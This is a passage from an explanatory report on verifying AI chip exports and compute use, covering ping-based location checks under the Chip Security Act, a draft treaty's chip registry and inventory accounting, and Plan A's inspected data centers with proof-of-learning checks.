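The first method is to periodically inspect or inventory the chips at the site where they are supposed to be. Nvidia already makes buyers of its most powerful servers accept visits and certify where and how they use the machines. But GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia often leaves the checks to local salespeople, its own or Supermicro's, who have an interest in selling more. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers and showed inspectors dummy servers. Prosecutors have also accused some inspectors of working with smugglers.

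Inspectors could expose dummy servers by making each chip prove its identity electronically during the visit. That would combine inspection with part of the ping method, which the bill allows.

The second method is a declaration by a company that all its chips are accounted for. The company must have its headquarters in the United States, be a subsidiary of a company that does, or be considered reliable by the secretary. It must also keep the chips under continuous, secure control during operation, repair and disposal. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft could probably meet these conditions in the data centers they run abroad. Since a few such companies own most of the world's AI computing power, declarations could cover a large share of exported chips at little expense.

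A declaration's reliability depends on the company's own records and honesty. Being American doesn't guarantee honesty, since one of the people charged in the Supermicro case co-founded the company. The requirement of continuous control is more useful because a company that runs the chips itself would notice if they disappeared, unlike one that only sold them to a foreign customer.

### How a ping limits a chip's location

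The third method is a ping, a short message a computer sends to measure how long the reply takes. MIT Technology Review considers it the hardest of the three to evade, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

It relies on a unique secret key that each advanced AI chip already contains. A chip can sign a message with this key to prove which chip it is. Cloud customers use this process, called attestation, to confirm that they are running on the hardware they are paying for.

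To check a location, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. When the reply arrives, the server stops the clock and checks the signature. The number has to be new each time, since otherwise a smuggler could replay an old reply from a computer near the server.

No signal travels faster than light, so the time on the clock sets a maximum distance:

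distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 5 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 kilometers per second, or 1,500 kilometers in 5 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. China's nearest province, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. Any valid reply within about 13 milliseconds would rule out both places.

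Real signals are slower than the formula assumes. Light in an optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs time to sign. Every extra millisecond adds 150 kilometers to the maximum distance, so a nearby chip can look far away. A smuggler could also slow the reply down, but can't make a distant chip look near, because no signal travels faster than light. Sending the traffic through a computer in Singapore doesn't help, since the challenge would still have to reach the chip in China and come back.

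A chip that is where it should be can therefore fail the test if its connection is slow, but a chip in China can't pass as long as its key is safe. How close the landmark server has to be depends on the geography. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. A server next to a chip on the Taiwanese side of that stretch would need a reply in less than 0.9 milliseconds, including the time for signing, to show that the chip is not on the Chinese side. It is much easier to show that a chip in Malaysia is not in China, because Malaysia is farther away.

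With several landmarks, each reply gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Finding its exact position remains difficult because it is hard to turn a delay into a realistic distance and to combine several uncertain distances into one position, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). "Hardware-enabled" methods rely on features of the chip itself. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light travels 20 miles and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so even that accuracy requires a nearby landmark and a very quick reply. But the Chip Security Act is meant to find out whether a chip has gone to China, which doesn't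 require an exact position. For most countries, a circle hundreds of kilometers wide is good enough.

This imprecision also gives the customer some privacy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version that would reveal even less, in which the chip contacts the landmark without identifying itself, measures the delay and certifies only that it is in a permitted area. This would need a more trustworthy chip than the basic method, because the chip, rather than the server, measures the delay.

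### How well it has worked in tests

Engineers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software on the same principle, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The H100 demonstration shows that a chip already on the market can be checked this way after a software update, but not how often the check would fail across a million chips in hundreds of data centers.

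Older research on ordinary internet servers gives some idea of the error rates. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes about 200 trials on PlanetLab, an international network of research computers. Half of the servers reported their true location and half a false one. Three surrounding computers timed each server's replies and compared those times with the delays between one another. The method accepted none of the false locations and rejected 2.4 percent of the true ones.

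These are good results for a small trial, but finding no errors in about 100 false claims is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 3 percent. Wrongly rejecting a true claim is easier to fix than accepting a false one, because the verifier can measure again, perhaps from a server with a better connection. Still, if 2.4 percent of a million exported chips failed a first check, someone would have to follow up on 24,000 chips. Chips in the same building share a connection, so failures would tend to cluster, and one call to a data center might resolve thousands at once.

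A more recent paper, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), tested the speed-of-light limit on a rented cloud machine with a GPU, comparing its true site with 11 decoy data centers around the world. The measured times were consistent with the true site and ruled out 9 of the decoys. The other two remained possible because ordinary pings often take indirect routes and networks give them low priority, which made the circles larger than necessary. Dedicated landmark servers near the permitted sites should do better.

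The experiment also showed that a landmark's registered position can be wrong. Of the 169 computers that responded, one reported a reply too fast for its registered position to be correct. The researchers could discard it because its result conflicted with the others. A government that relied on a single landmark in each country would not have this protection, so it would need several and would have to be sure of their locations.

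### What a ping misses

A chip can respond to a location check only while it has power and a network connection. Chips spend weeks in transit and sometimes months in warehouses, and smugglers tend to move them at these stages. Epoch AI's figures suggest that about a fifth of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 was not in operation. A chip that has never responded could therefore be waiting for a new data center to open or being smuggled to China.

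Once a chip is in China, its new owner can disconnect it from the outside network and keep using it, because the Chip Security Act does not direct anyone to make chips stop working. The disconnected chip would not respond to location pings, so the pings would not reveal that it was in China.

So the system would mainly produce a list of chips that don't respond. The bill would let the secretary require companies to report chips whose location they can't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs. The list would help BIS's few officers abroad choose where to go, but it would be of little use unless officials investigated the chips on it.

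Physical access to the hardware is a more serious problem. If smugglers could extract a chip's secret key, they could install it in another computer near the landmark, which would answer on time while the real chip ran in China. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that location checks would be much more trustworthy if chips protected their keys better against extraction. Each chip has its own key, so extraction might be too expensive if smugglers had to open up every chip in a laboratory. A software flaw that exposed thousands of keys at once would be far worse.

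CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticized a draft of the bill for not specifying what should happen if someone compromised the protected part of a chip or faked its signals. Huizenga's June version partly addresses this by letting the secretary require companies to report tampering attempts, and by requiring the later studies to estimate what it would cost to get around each method on a large scale. It still leaves the technical response to the regulations.

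Finally, a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. At the Senate hearing on December 3, Scott complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could all pass a location check by answering a ping promptly from their permitted sites.

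### What it would cost

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that running a ping-based verification system would cost under $1 million. CSET concluded in September 2026 that pings were the cheapest of the methods in the bill, according to Infobae. This makes sense because a landmark is an ordinary server that can check many chips, whereas each inspection requires people to travel.

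The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version the House committee approved in March would cost BIS $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That is about the price of 300 of Nvidia's B300 chips. The money would pay for the equivalent of 10 full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write the regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports to Congress.

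These estimates cover different things. The IAPS figure is too small to include the staff that CBO expects, who would cost $2.4 million in a full year. CBO lists no staff for visiting data centers where chips have stopped responding. If BIS had to make such visits in dozens of countries, they would probably cost more than everything else.

CBO expects the cost to private companies of giving BIS information to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats a burden on business as large. This estimate covers only companies that don't need an export license. CBO doesn't count the security mechanisms as a mandate, because exporters have no right to a license. Its estimate therefore leaves out what Nvidia would spend on the software and what customers would spend on installing it.

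### The dispute over whether it can work

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

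Foster's account is weak evidence on its own. He is a cosponsor of the bill, he acknowledged that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. However, he is better placed than most politicians to follow a technical discussion, as a former particle physicist who has designed chips. Independent experts also told Reuters that chip-tracking technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it.

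In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. In October 2026 Nvidia still maintained that the diversion of American chips was insignificant, contrary to Epoch AI's estimates.

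On November 30, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared at the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Fleet Intelligence will verify which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them, and Nvidia will also visit sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

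Nvidia said that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is only about 1 percent of the chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have made in 2025 and 2026. Voltgrid News points out that the company gave no starting date for the new requirement. Nvidia also did not disclose how it would enforce the rule or what would happen to a customer that refused, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

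A requirement like this might have settled the dispute over how many imported chips Megaspeed still had. Fleet Intelligence could have shown which ones were running and where. It could not have located chips that had never been switched on, so someone would still have had to ask about those.

After the announcement, the industry association's word "untested" is hard to defend. It is still arguable that a system able to withstand smugglers who own the hardware and have plenty of time is "potentially infeasible." The companies using Fleet Intelligence so far are mostly customers who want to monitor their own chips and have no reason to attack the software, so its performance with them is little evidence of how it would perform with a front company.

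Trade associations have also argued that the technology must first be "validated at a global deployment scale". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that this is impossible as long as the same associations oppose deploying it. It adds that Nvidia has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The associations' objection has some merit against an immediate worldwide requirement, but much less against the June version of the bill, which would let the secretary start with a few countries where diversion is common and extend the checks if they worked.

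The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location features would create new vulnerabilities. Foreign buyers may also distrust any chip that reports to an American server. Any software that answers outside messages can contain mistakes, but AI chips already run attestation software and report their temperature and power use. The added risk therefore depends on how much new code the checks need and what that code can access. A program that only signs a random number is safer than one that can change how the chip operates.

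### Licenses to operate a chip

Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced processor, according to Infobae. Each chip would have to verify its license before connecting. He had already described to Reuters a similar idea, in which regulators would track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up.

The greatest weakness of location checks is that they can't stop a missing chip from working. An operating license would address this by making a stolen chip useless unless the thief could break the protection. Smuggling would become much less profitable, even if officials never found out where the chips had gone.

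Mistakes would also have worse consequences. If a bad connection causes a location check to fail, the data center has to answer some questions, but if it causes a license check to fail, the data center may have to stop work. Smugglers would also have far more reason to break into the chip. Today they can defeat a ping by not answering it, but under Foster's plan they couldn't use the chip at all without breaking into it, so its protection would have to be stronger.

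## The draft superintelligence treaty: inspecting factories and registering chips

The Chip Security Act would cover chips only after they were exported. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would require monitoring of each AI chip from the factory until an inspector certified its destruction. It would apply in the United States and China as much as anywhere else. MIRI is best known for arguing that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. No government has adopted the draft, but it is the most complete public design for monitoring chip production.

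### What the treaty would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nobody could use more than 10^24 operations to train a new model, or more than 10^23 to train an existing one further. Training a new model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller training runs would need no permission. These limits are strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, but governments would ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

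The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would keep the chip records and coordinate inspections.

Outsiders can't see how many operations a data center performs, but they can count its chips. The treaty therefore limits how many chips anyone may keep outside inspected sites to the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit follows from a simple calculation:

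training time = operations / (chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use)

Scher and colleagues assume that a developer achieves half of an H100's 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At that rate, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone cheating with 16 chips could do some training without permission, but the banned kind would take too long to be practical.

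A company could keep two standard eight-chip servers in a building, but a third would bring all of them under inspection. Chips in different buildings count together if they work on the same task or exchange data faster than 25 gigabits per second.

### Rules for factories, data centers and transfers

Inspectors would monitor AI chips from the production of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through testing, packaging and server assembly, until the chips were running in a declared data center. A plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap annual production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

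Governments would have 120 days to bring every existing cluster above the 16-chip limit into a declared site. Large data centers could stay where they are, under their current owners. Smaller clusters might have to move to a shared site, and their owners would use them over the internet. By the same deadline, each government would submit a register of these clusters and then update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them.

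Anyone moving AI chips, even within one country, would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. The technical body would normally approve sales between member countries and refuse sales to non-members. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, even between members, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a factory can keep supplying new ones.

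The trade restrictions cover far more than AI chips. Members would need authorization to sell non-members any chip made on a 28-nanometer or more advanced process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. The draft doesn't specify whether they would also need authorization to sell a finished phone.

### How a registry would follow a chip

The draft leaves the detailed procedures to annexes that nobody has written. A workable registry would probably start tracking a chip before it has a serial number. A fab makes many dies on one wafer and tests each one, so it can identify a die by its wafer number and position. The packaging plant would link those records to the finished chip's serial number.

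A printed serial number is easy to remove or copy, as the hairdryer in the Supermicro case allegedly showed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a determined adversary could defeat basic serial numbers. They suggest giving each chip a way to prove its identity electronically, such as the secret key used in location checks. The registry would store the matching public key, so an inspector could have the chip sign a new message and check the signature against that key.

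Every company that handled the chip would then record receiving it and sending it on, creating a chain of custody. If a packaging plant reports sending 10,000 chips and the server assembler reports receiving 9,800, an inspector knows where to look for the other 200. The check fails if both companies lie, so inspectors would also have to visit warehouses and data centers to compare the records with the chips.

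Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If 1 percent of the chips on a register were missing, an inspector who asked to see 300 chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one was missing. This works only if the operator doesn't know in advance which chips will be chosen and can't bring in chips from elsewhere during the visit. Sampling can't reveal a chip that was never registered.

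Owners could not simply throw away broken or surplus chips. The treaty treats these as working chips until someone destroys them under supervision and the technical body receives a certificate. Otherwise, a smuggler could report a working chip as broken and sell it. Owners would also need permission to salvage parts.

### From uncertain yields to missing chips

The registry's basic check is the same one that a shop uses for its stock:

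inventory difference = opening stock + production − retirements − closing count

If every record is right and nobody has taken anything, the difference is zero. Operators of nuclear plants use a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium. For chips, the production figure is the hardest to check independently, because a fab can't exactly predict its yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work.

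Suppose a fab processes 100,000 wafers a year. A standard wafer is 300 millimeters across and has room for about 60 of the largest AI dies, so the fab makes 6 million dies. If inspectors estimate the yield at 70 percent, they expect 4.2 million working dies. (The wafer count and the yield are invented for this example, as are the stocks below.) An error of 3 percentage points in the yield estimate would change the result by 180,000 dies. With one die per chip, that is more than 11,000 times the number of chips that the treaty lets anyone keep uninspected.

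| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10,000,000 |
| Estimated production | + 4,200,000 |
| Certified retirements | − 200,000 |
| Expected stock | 14,000,000 |
| Closing count | − 13,900,000 |
| Inventory difference | 100,000 |

These 100,000 chips may not exist. If the true yield was 68.3 percent, the fab made only 4.1 million chips and none are missing, but if it was 73 percent, 280,000 are missing. The inspectors can't tell what the true yield was, and 100,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours.

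Inspectors could avoid estimating the yield by accounting for all 6 million dies, including the faulty ones. The fab tests each die anyway, so it could report every result. But a dishonest manager could record good dies as faulty and sell them as scrap, so inspectors would have to guard the roughly 1.8 million dies rejected each year until they were destroyed, and retest some of them. Manufacturers also sell many slightly faulty dies with the bad parts switched off, so the registry would need to record more than "good" or "faulty".

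Inspectors could also compare the three memory makers' sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with the number of finished chips. Each Blackwell die needs four stacks of HBM, so someone who diverted 180,000 dies would need 720,000 stacks to turn them into normal products. This check is weaker for chips that use ordinary memory, as half of Huawei's 2026 output was expected to do.

### What inspectors could do in a fab

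Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors would check a plant's capacity, audit its stocks, interview employees and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart rate these measures and several related ones as follows:

| Measure | Feasibility | Time to design and introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs | High | Under 1 year |
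| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting and identifying chips in data centers | High | Under 1 year |
| Export controls shared by treaty members | High | Under 2 years |
| Chain of custody through the supply chain | Medium | 1 to 3 years |

"High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means that some innovation is necessary but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. They assume that governments want the measure as urgently as the US government wanted to prevent terrorism after September 11, 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. The table therefore rates engineering difficulty and is little guide to whether governments will agree to the measures. Scher and Thiergart also warn that shared export controls may not hold if a member later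 decides to break the agreement.

Scher is an author of both the ratings and the treaty, so the ratings are not independent support for the treaty. A report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly concluded that some possible AI agreements would be about as verifiable as older agreements on sensitive information and dual-use resources, but Scher was also one of the report's many contributors.

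Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles as a precedent for monitoring factories. For 13 years, inspectors at the gates of former missile plants could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and, in some cases, X-ray them. The treaty shows that rival powers have accepted foreign inspectors at military factories. It is less helpful as a model for how to inspect chip factories, because the largest AI die is about 3 centimeters square and fits in a pocket. Chip inspectors would have to work inside the plant, where they could see trade secrets.

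The same fabs also make processors for phones and laptops. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors could easily tell AI chips apart by their large amounts of HBM and circuits for multiplying matrices. HBM is a good sign in a finished chip, but inspectors wouldn't see it at the fab because a packaging plant adds it later. At the fab, they would have to rely on the die's size and design. Chip designers guard their designs closely, and some of the fab's customers would have nothing to do with AI.

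Inspectors could reduce this intrusion by ignoring dies below a certain size and examining the designs of larger ones. Designers might respond by splitting an AI chip into many small dies and joining them in the package, so packaging plants would need inspectors as well.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious than the "high" rating suggests. It reviews ways to confirm that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. This matters less for counting chips than for trusting the electronic identity inside them. If a government secretly altered a chip so that others could copy its key, several chips might use an identity registered to one. Ilhan and colleagues propose combining checks, applying the strictest to the most critical chips, and using neutral verifiers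 who share only the necessary data.

The version of the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises the possibility of banning new AI chips altogether if monitoring production proved impossible. Inspectors would then look for any new AI chips, rather than for a discrepancy among millions. But the world would lose all the legitimate uses of those chips, and inspectors would still have to visit fabs to confirm that they weren't making AI chips.

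### The dies that reached Huawei

TSMC's deliveries to Huawei through Sophgo are a useful test of these rules, because a known fab made the dies for a paying customer. The case became public in October 2024, after the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

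An inventory check at TSMC would have found no discrepancy, so inspectors there would have helped only if they had also asked why a little-known company needed millions of large AI dies.

The treaty's later steps might have caught the scheme even if the earlier ones had missed it. Monitoring would continue through packaging and assembly until the chips reached a declared data center, so a customer could not take the dies out of the system. Sophgo would have had to show where millions of dies went next. If it had named a false packaging plant, inspectors could have visited it. A front company that had answered the seller's questions would still struggle to show inspectors the chips each time they came to count them.

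This only works if the registry covers bare dies. Most descriptions of a chip registry start with finished chips, and a registry like that would have recorded nothing when the dies left TSMC. Inspectors would also have needed access to Huawei. If China stayed outside the treaty and the dies got there, inspectors could tell from the registry that they were missing but couldn't retrieve them.

### Chips sold before the registry

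New production will soon far exceed the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues still want governments to find the older chips, since even a small share of them would be enough for a forbidden training run. The older chips matter less for export controls, which mainly aim to limit China's total computing power.

Their plan is to find the largest clusters first. The deadlines roughly match the time that each cluster would need to reach the training limit:

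| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | About 1 day | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The first deadlines are realistic only if governments start looking for chips before the treaty takes effect, and Scher and colleagues expect them to. Satellites can detect large sites, and power companies know who uses the most electricity. Inspectors might visit aluminum smelters to check that nobody has turned them into data centers. For smaller clusters, authorities would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, undercover operations and payments to people who hand in their chips.

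This schedule conflicts with the treaty, which gives governments 120 days to locate and register every cluster above 16 chips. The smallest clusters are expected to take up to two years to find, so many governments would miss the legal deadline while acting honestly. That would make it harder to distinguish them from governments that were hiding chips.

Most chips are in a few large data centers, so a search could quickly cover most of the world's computing power. The remaining chips could still be dangerous. A government that hid 1,000 clusters of 16 chips would have 16,000 chips, enough in theory to reach the training limit in less than a day. Today, slow connections between the sites would make this take much longer. Scher and Thiergart expect methods for training across distant sites to improve, and the treaty would ban research on such methods.

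More efficient training methods would also undermine the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same protection, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than 1 after three, when inspectors would have reason to check people's home computers. This is the main reason the treaty restricts research as well as chips, and why its chip rules would probably not last long without the research ban.

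### Whether China would agree

China would have to admit foreign inspectors to SMIC's fabs, Huawei's new plants and its own large data centers. The benefits to China would also be considerable. It would gain a veto over the system, inspectors in American data centers and easier access to foreign AI chips, since the treaty presumes approval for sales between members. The treaty would also stop American companies from extending their lead over China in AI.

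However, the treaty would keep China behind in making chips. It bans research that improves the manufacture of AI chips, and the United States could veto any sale of advanced lithography machines. China has spent years trying to end its dependence on foreign chipmakers, and it would have to stop while TSMC kept its better factories. Scher and colleagues don't offer China a way to catch up. China would probably demand one, but new Chinese factories would make it easier for China to leave the treaty later.

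Taiwan is another difficulty because China claims it and TSMC is based there. Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States, without being a party to the main nuclear treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest doing the same for chips. That would avoid the question of Taiwan's status, though chip inspections would matter far more to Taiwan's economy than nuclear ones do.

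The treaty's drafters acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept it. They propose starting with voluntary disclosures and building up to binding limits. The United States and its partners could also register the chips made by TSMC and Samsung without waiting for China. Registration would help against smuggling but could not assure either side that the other had no secret project.

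### Why the United States has no registry yet

Americans had proposed chip registries well before the treaty. Scher and Thiergart list several earlier works on the idea, including a 2023 paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, who later estimated how many chips smugglers had taken to China. Fist and Grunewald wanted BIS to record who held exported AI chips and to inspect a random sample. That same year, Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a directory of chip owners as part of a system for checking how they trained AI models.

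The US government came closest to a domestic register in October 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters, though not individual chips. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. BIS proposed detailed rules in September 2024 but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

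The registry for exported chips never reached the stage of a proposed rule. BIS probably lacked the staff to run one, given how few officers it had for checks abroad, and its export powers don't cover chips that stay in the country. A registry also needs chip companies' cooperation, and their trade association opposed even the looser tracking in the Chip Security Act. None of these obstacles is technical. Nvidia already knows the serial numbers of the chips it sells, and the act would let the Commerce Secretary set up a registry of exported chips.

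## Plan A: checking what chips are used for in registered data centers

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban large training runs. Plan A, a proposal from July 2026, would instead let the United States and China keep training more capable AI, but slowly and in data centers that both could inspect. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing, not just how many there were, because the same registered chips could run a permitted model or train a forbidden one. Researchers have designed several ways to check this, but nobody has shown that they work against a government that wants to cheat.

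### What Plan A would require

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year scenario in which the two governments make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stressed in their announcement that the scenario describes what they think should happen, not what they expect to happen.

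*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* summarizes the chip rules on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote a little of the scenario. Chip factories, the companies that buy chips and the data centers that house them would all register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell. Data centers would have to be very secure against cyberattacks, and those that trained AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. They would also have to be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, either government could halt the chips at any time.

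Most of this resembles the registry in the draft treaty, but Plan A adds a system for keeping the chips in use. The two governments would move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centers called "whitesites", and each could send auditors to the other's sites. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models there, up to a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same rate. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matched the most capable people, and spend about ten years using that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

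The draft treaty would also monitor data centers, with many of the same methods, but it has the simpler fallback of requiring operators to switch off chips if inspectors could not verify how they were being used. Plan A could do this only briefly, because the benefits it offers both countries depend on the data centers running.

### The chips that nobody finds

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Most are in data centers that would be hard to hide because they are so large and use so much electricity. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

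The remaining 1.5 percent is a lot of chips. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and 1.5 percent of that is 300,000. Epoch AI estimated that China had 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, of which 1.5 percent is 30,000. If China's stock doubled every nine months through 2028, the pace Epoch AI estimates for the world's sales, that 1.5 percent would grow to 480,000 by 2029, though China's stock may grow more slowly.

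30,000 hidden chips would seriously undermine the draft treaty, because they could reach its limit of 10^24 operations in about nine hours. Plan A can tolerate them because it relies on the monitored companies staying far ahead. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using almost sixty times as much computing power as those chips would provide. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project calculated a country would need more than a decade to turn the hidden 1.5 percent into a decisive military advantage.

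That calculation depends on how much a shortage of chips slows AI research. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026), by one of the scenario's writers, gives a best guess that a tenth of the computing power would make the critical period of rapid AI progress last six times as long, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship holds for larger gaps, a project with a sixtieth of the computing power would be about 24 times slower, so progress that would take the leader six months would take the hidden project 12 years. At the low end of Larsen's range, it would take less than five years.

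Larsen acknowledges that the team disagreed about covert projects and is still very unsure about them. The 98.5 percent is also a forecast, since no government has searched for AI chips on this scale. Epoch AI's outside estimate of smuggled chips alone has a range that spans more than forty times the 30,000 chips that Plan A would leave unfound in China. Inspectors working inside China with its government's help should do much better, but they would depend on the same government they were checking.

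A hidden project could also catch up by stealing a finished model, which takes far fewer chips to run than to train, so Plan A's data centers need strong security. In the scenario, the two countries quickly become confident that they can prevent theft, and they resume building more capable models in January 2030. Larsen lists as an open question whether they could know so early that their security was good enough.

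### What inspectors would need to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. For the work that a data center declares, inspectors must confirm that its models and their outputs were produced as the operator says, and that the models, data and code have any properties the agreement requires, such as passing a safety test. Inspectors must also check that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

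The search for hidden chips depends mainly on factory counts and registries, but the other three tasks require evidence from inside the data center, where companies keep their most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which excludes universities and small companies. They also point out that verification can show only whether a country followed a rule. A model trained within the permitted number of operations could still be dangerous, and better inspections would not fix a rule that allowed it.

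### Declarations and repeated calculations

An operator might declare that it used 10,000 particular chips throughout March to train a certain model with certain code and data. This declaration would be weak evidence on its own, because the operator could write it to suit whatever the inspectors asked about. Self-reporting does not replace outside checks, according to a brief for the United Nations (2025).

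Cryptography makes it harder for the operator to alter its records undetected. While the work is under way, the operator calculates a short fingerprint (a hash) of each record and gives it to the inspectors, but keeps the record itself private. If the inspectors later ask for a record, they can recalculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one they were given. The two would differ if the record had been altered.

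Inspectors can then repeat part of the training. During training, a developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model. An inspector picks one of these copies at random, continues the training with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. Researchers call this proof of learning. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Yonadav Shavit, who proposed the directory of chip owners in 2023, adapted this method for government inspections.

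A small random sample can be enough, as when inspectors count registered chips. In a training run with 100,000 saved copies, repeating 300 of the steps between them would use only 0.3 percent of the original run's computing power and would very probably expose an operator who had falsified 1 percent of the steps. The operator must hand over all the fingerprints before learning which steps the inspector has chosen.

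When inspectors repeat a computation, their results may not match the operator's exactly, even if the operator is honest. Thousands of chips working in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and these small errors build up over many steps. Inspectors therefore have to accept some deviation, which a dishonest operator could exploit. Baker and colleagues also want tests that recognize code or data designed to defeat this check.

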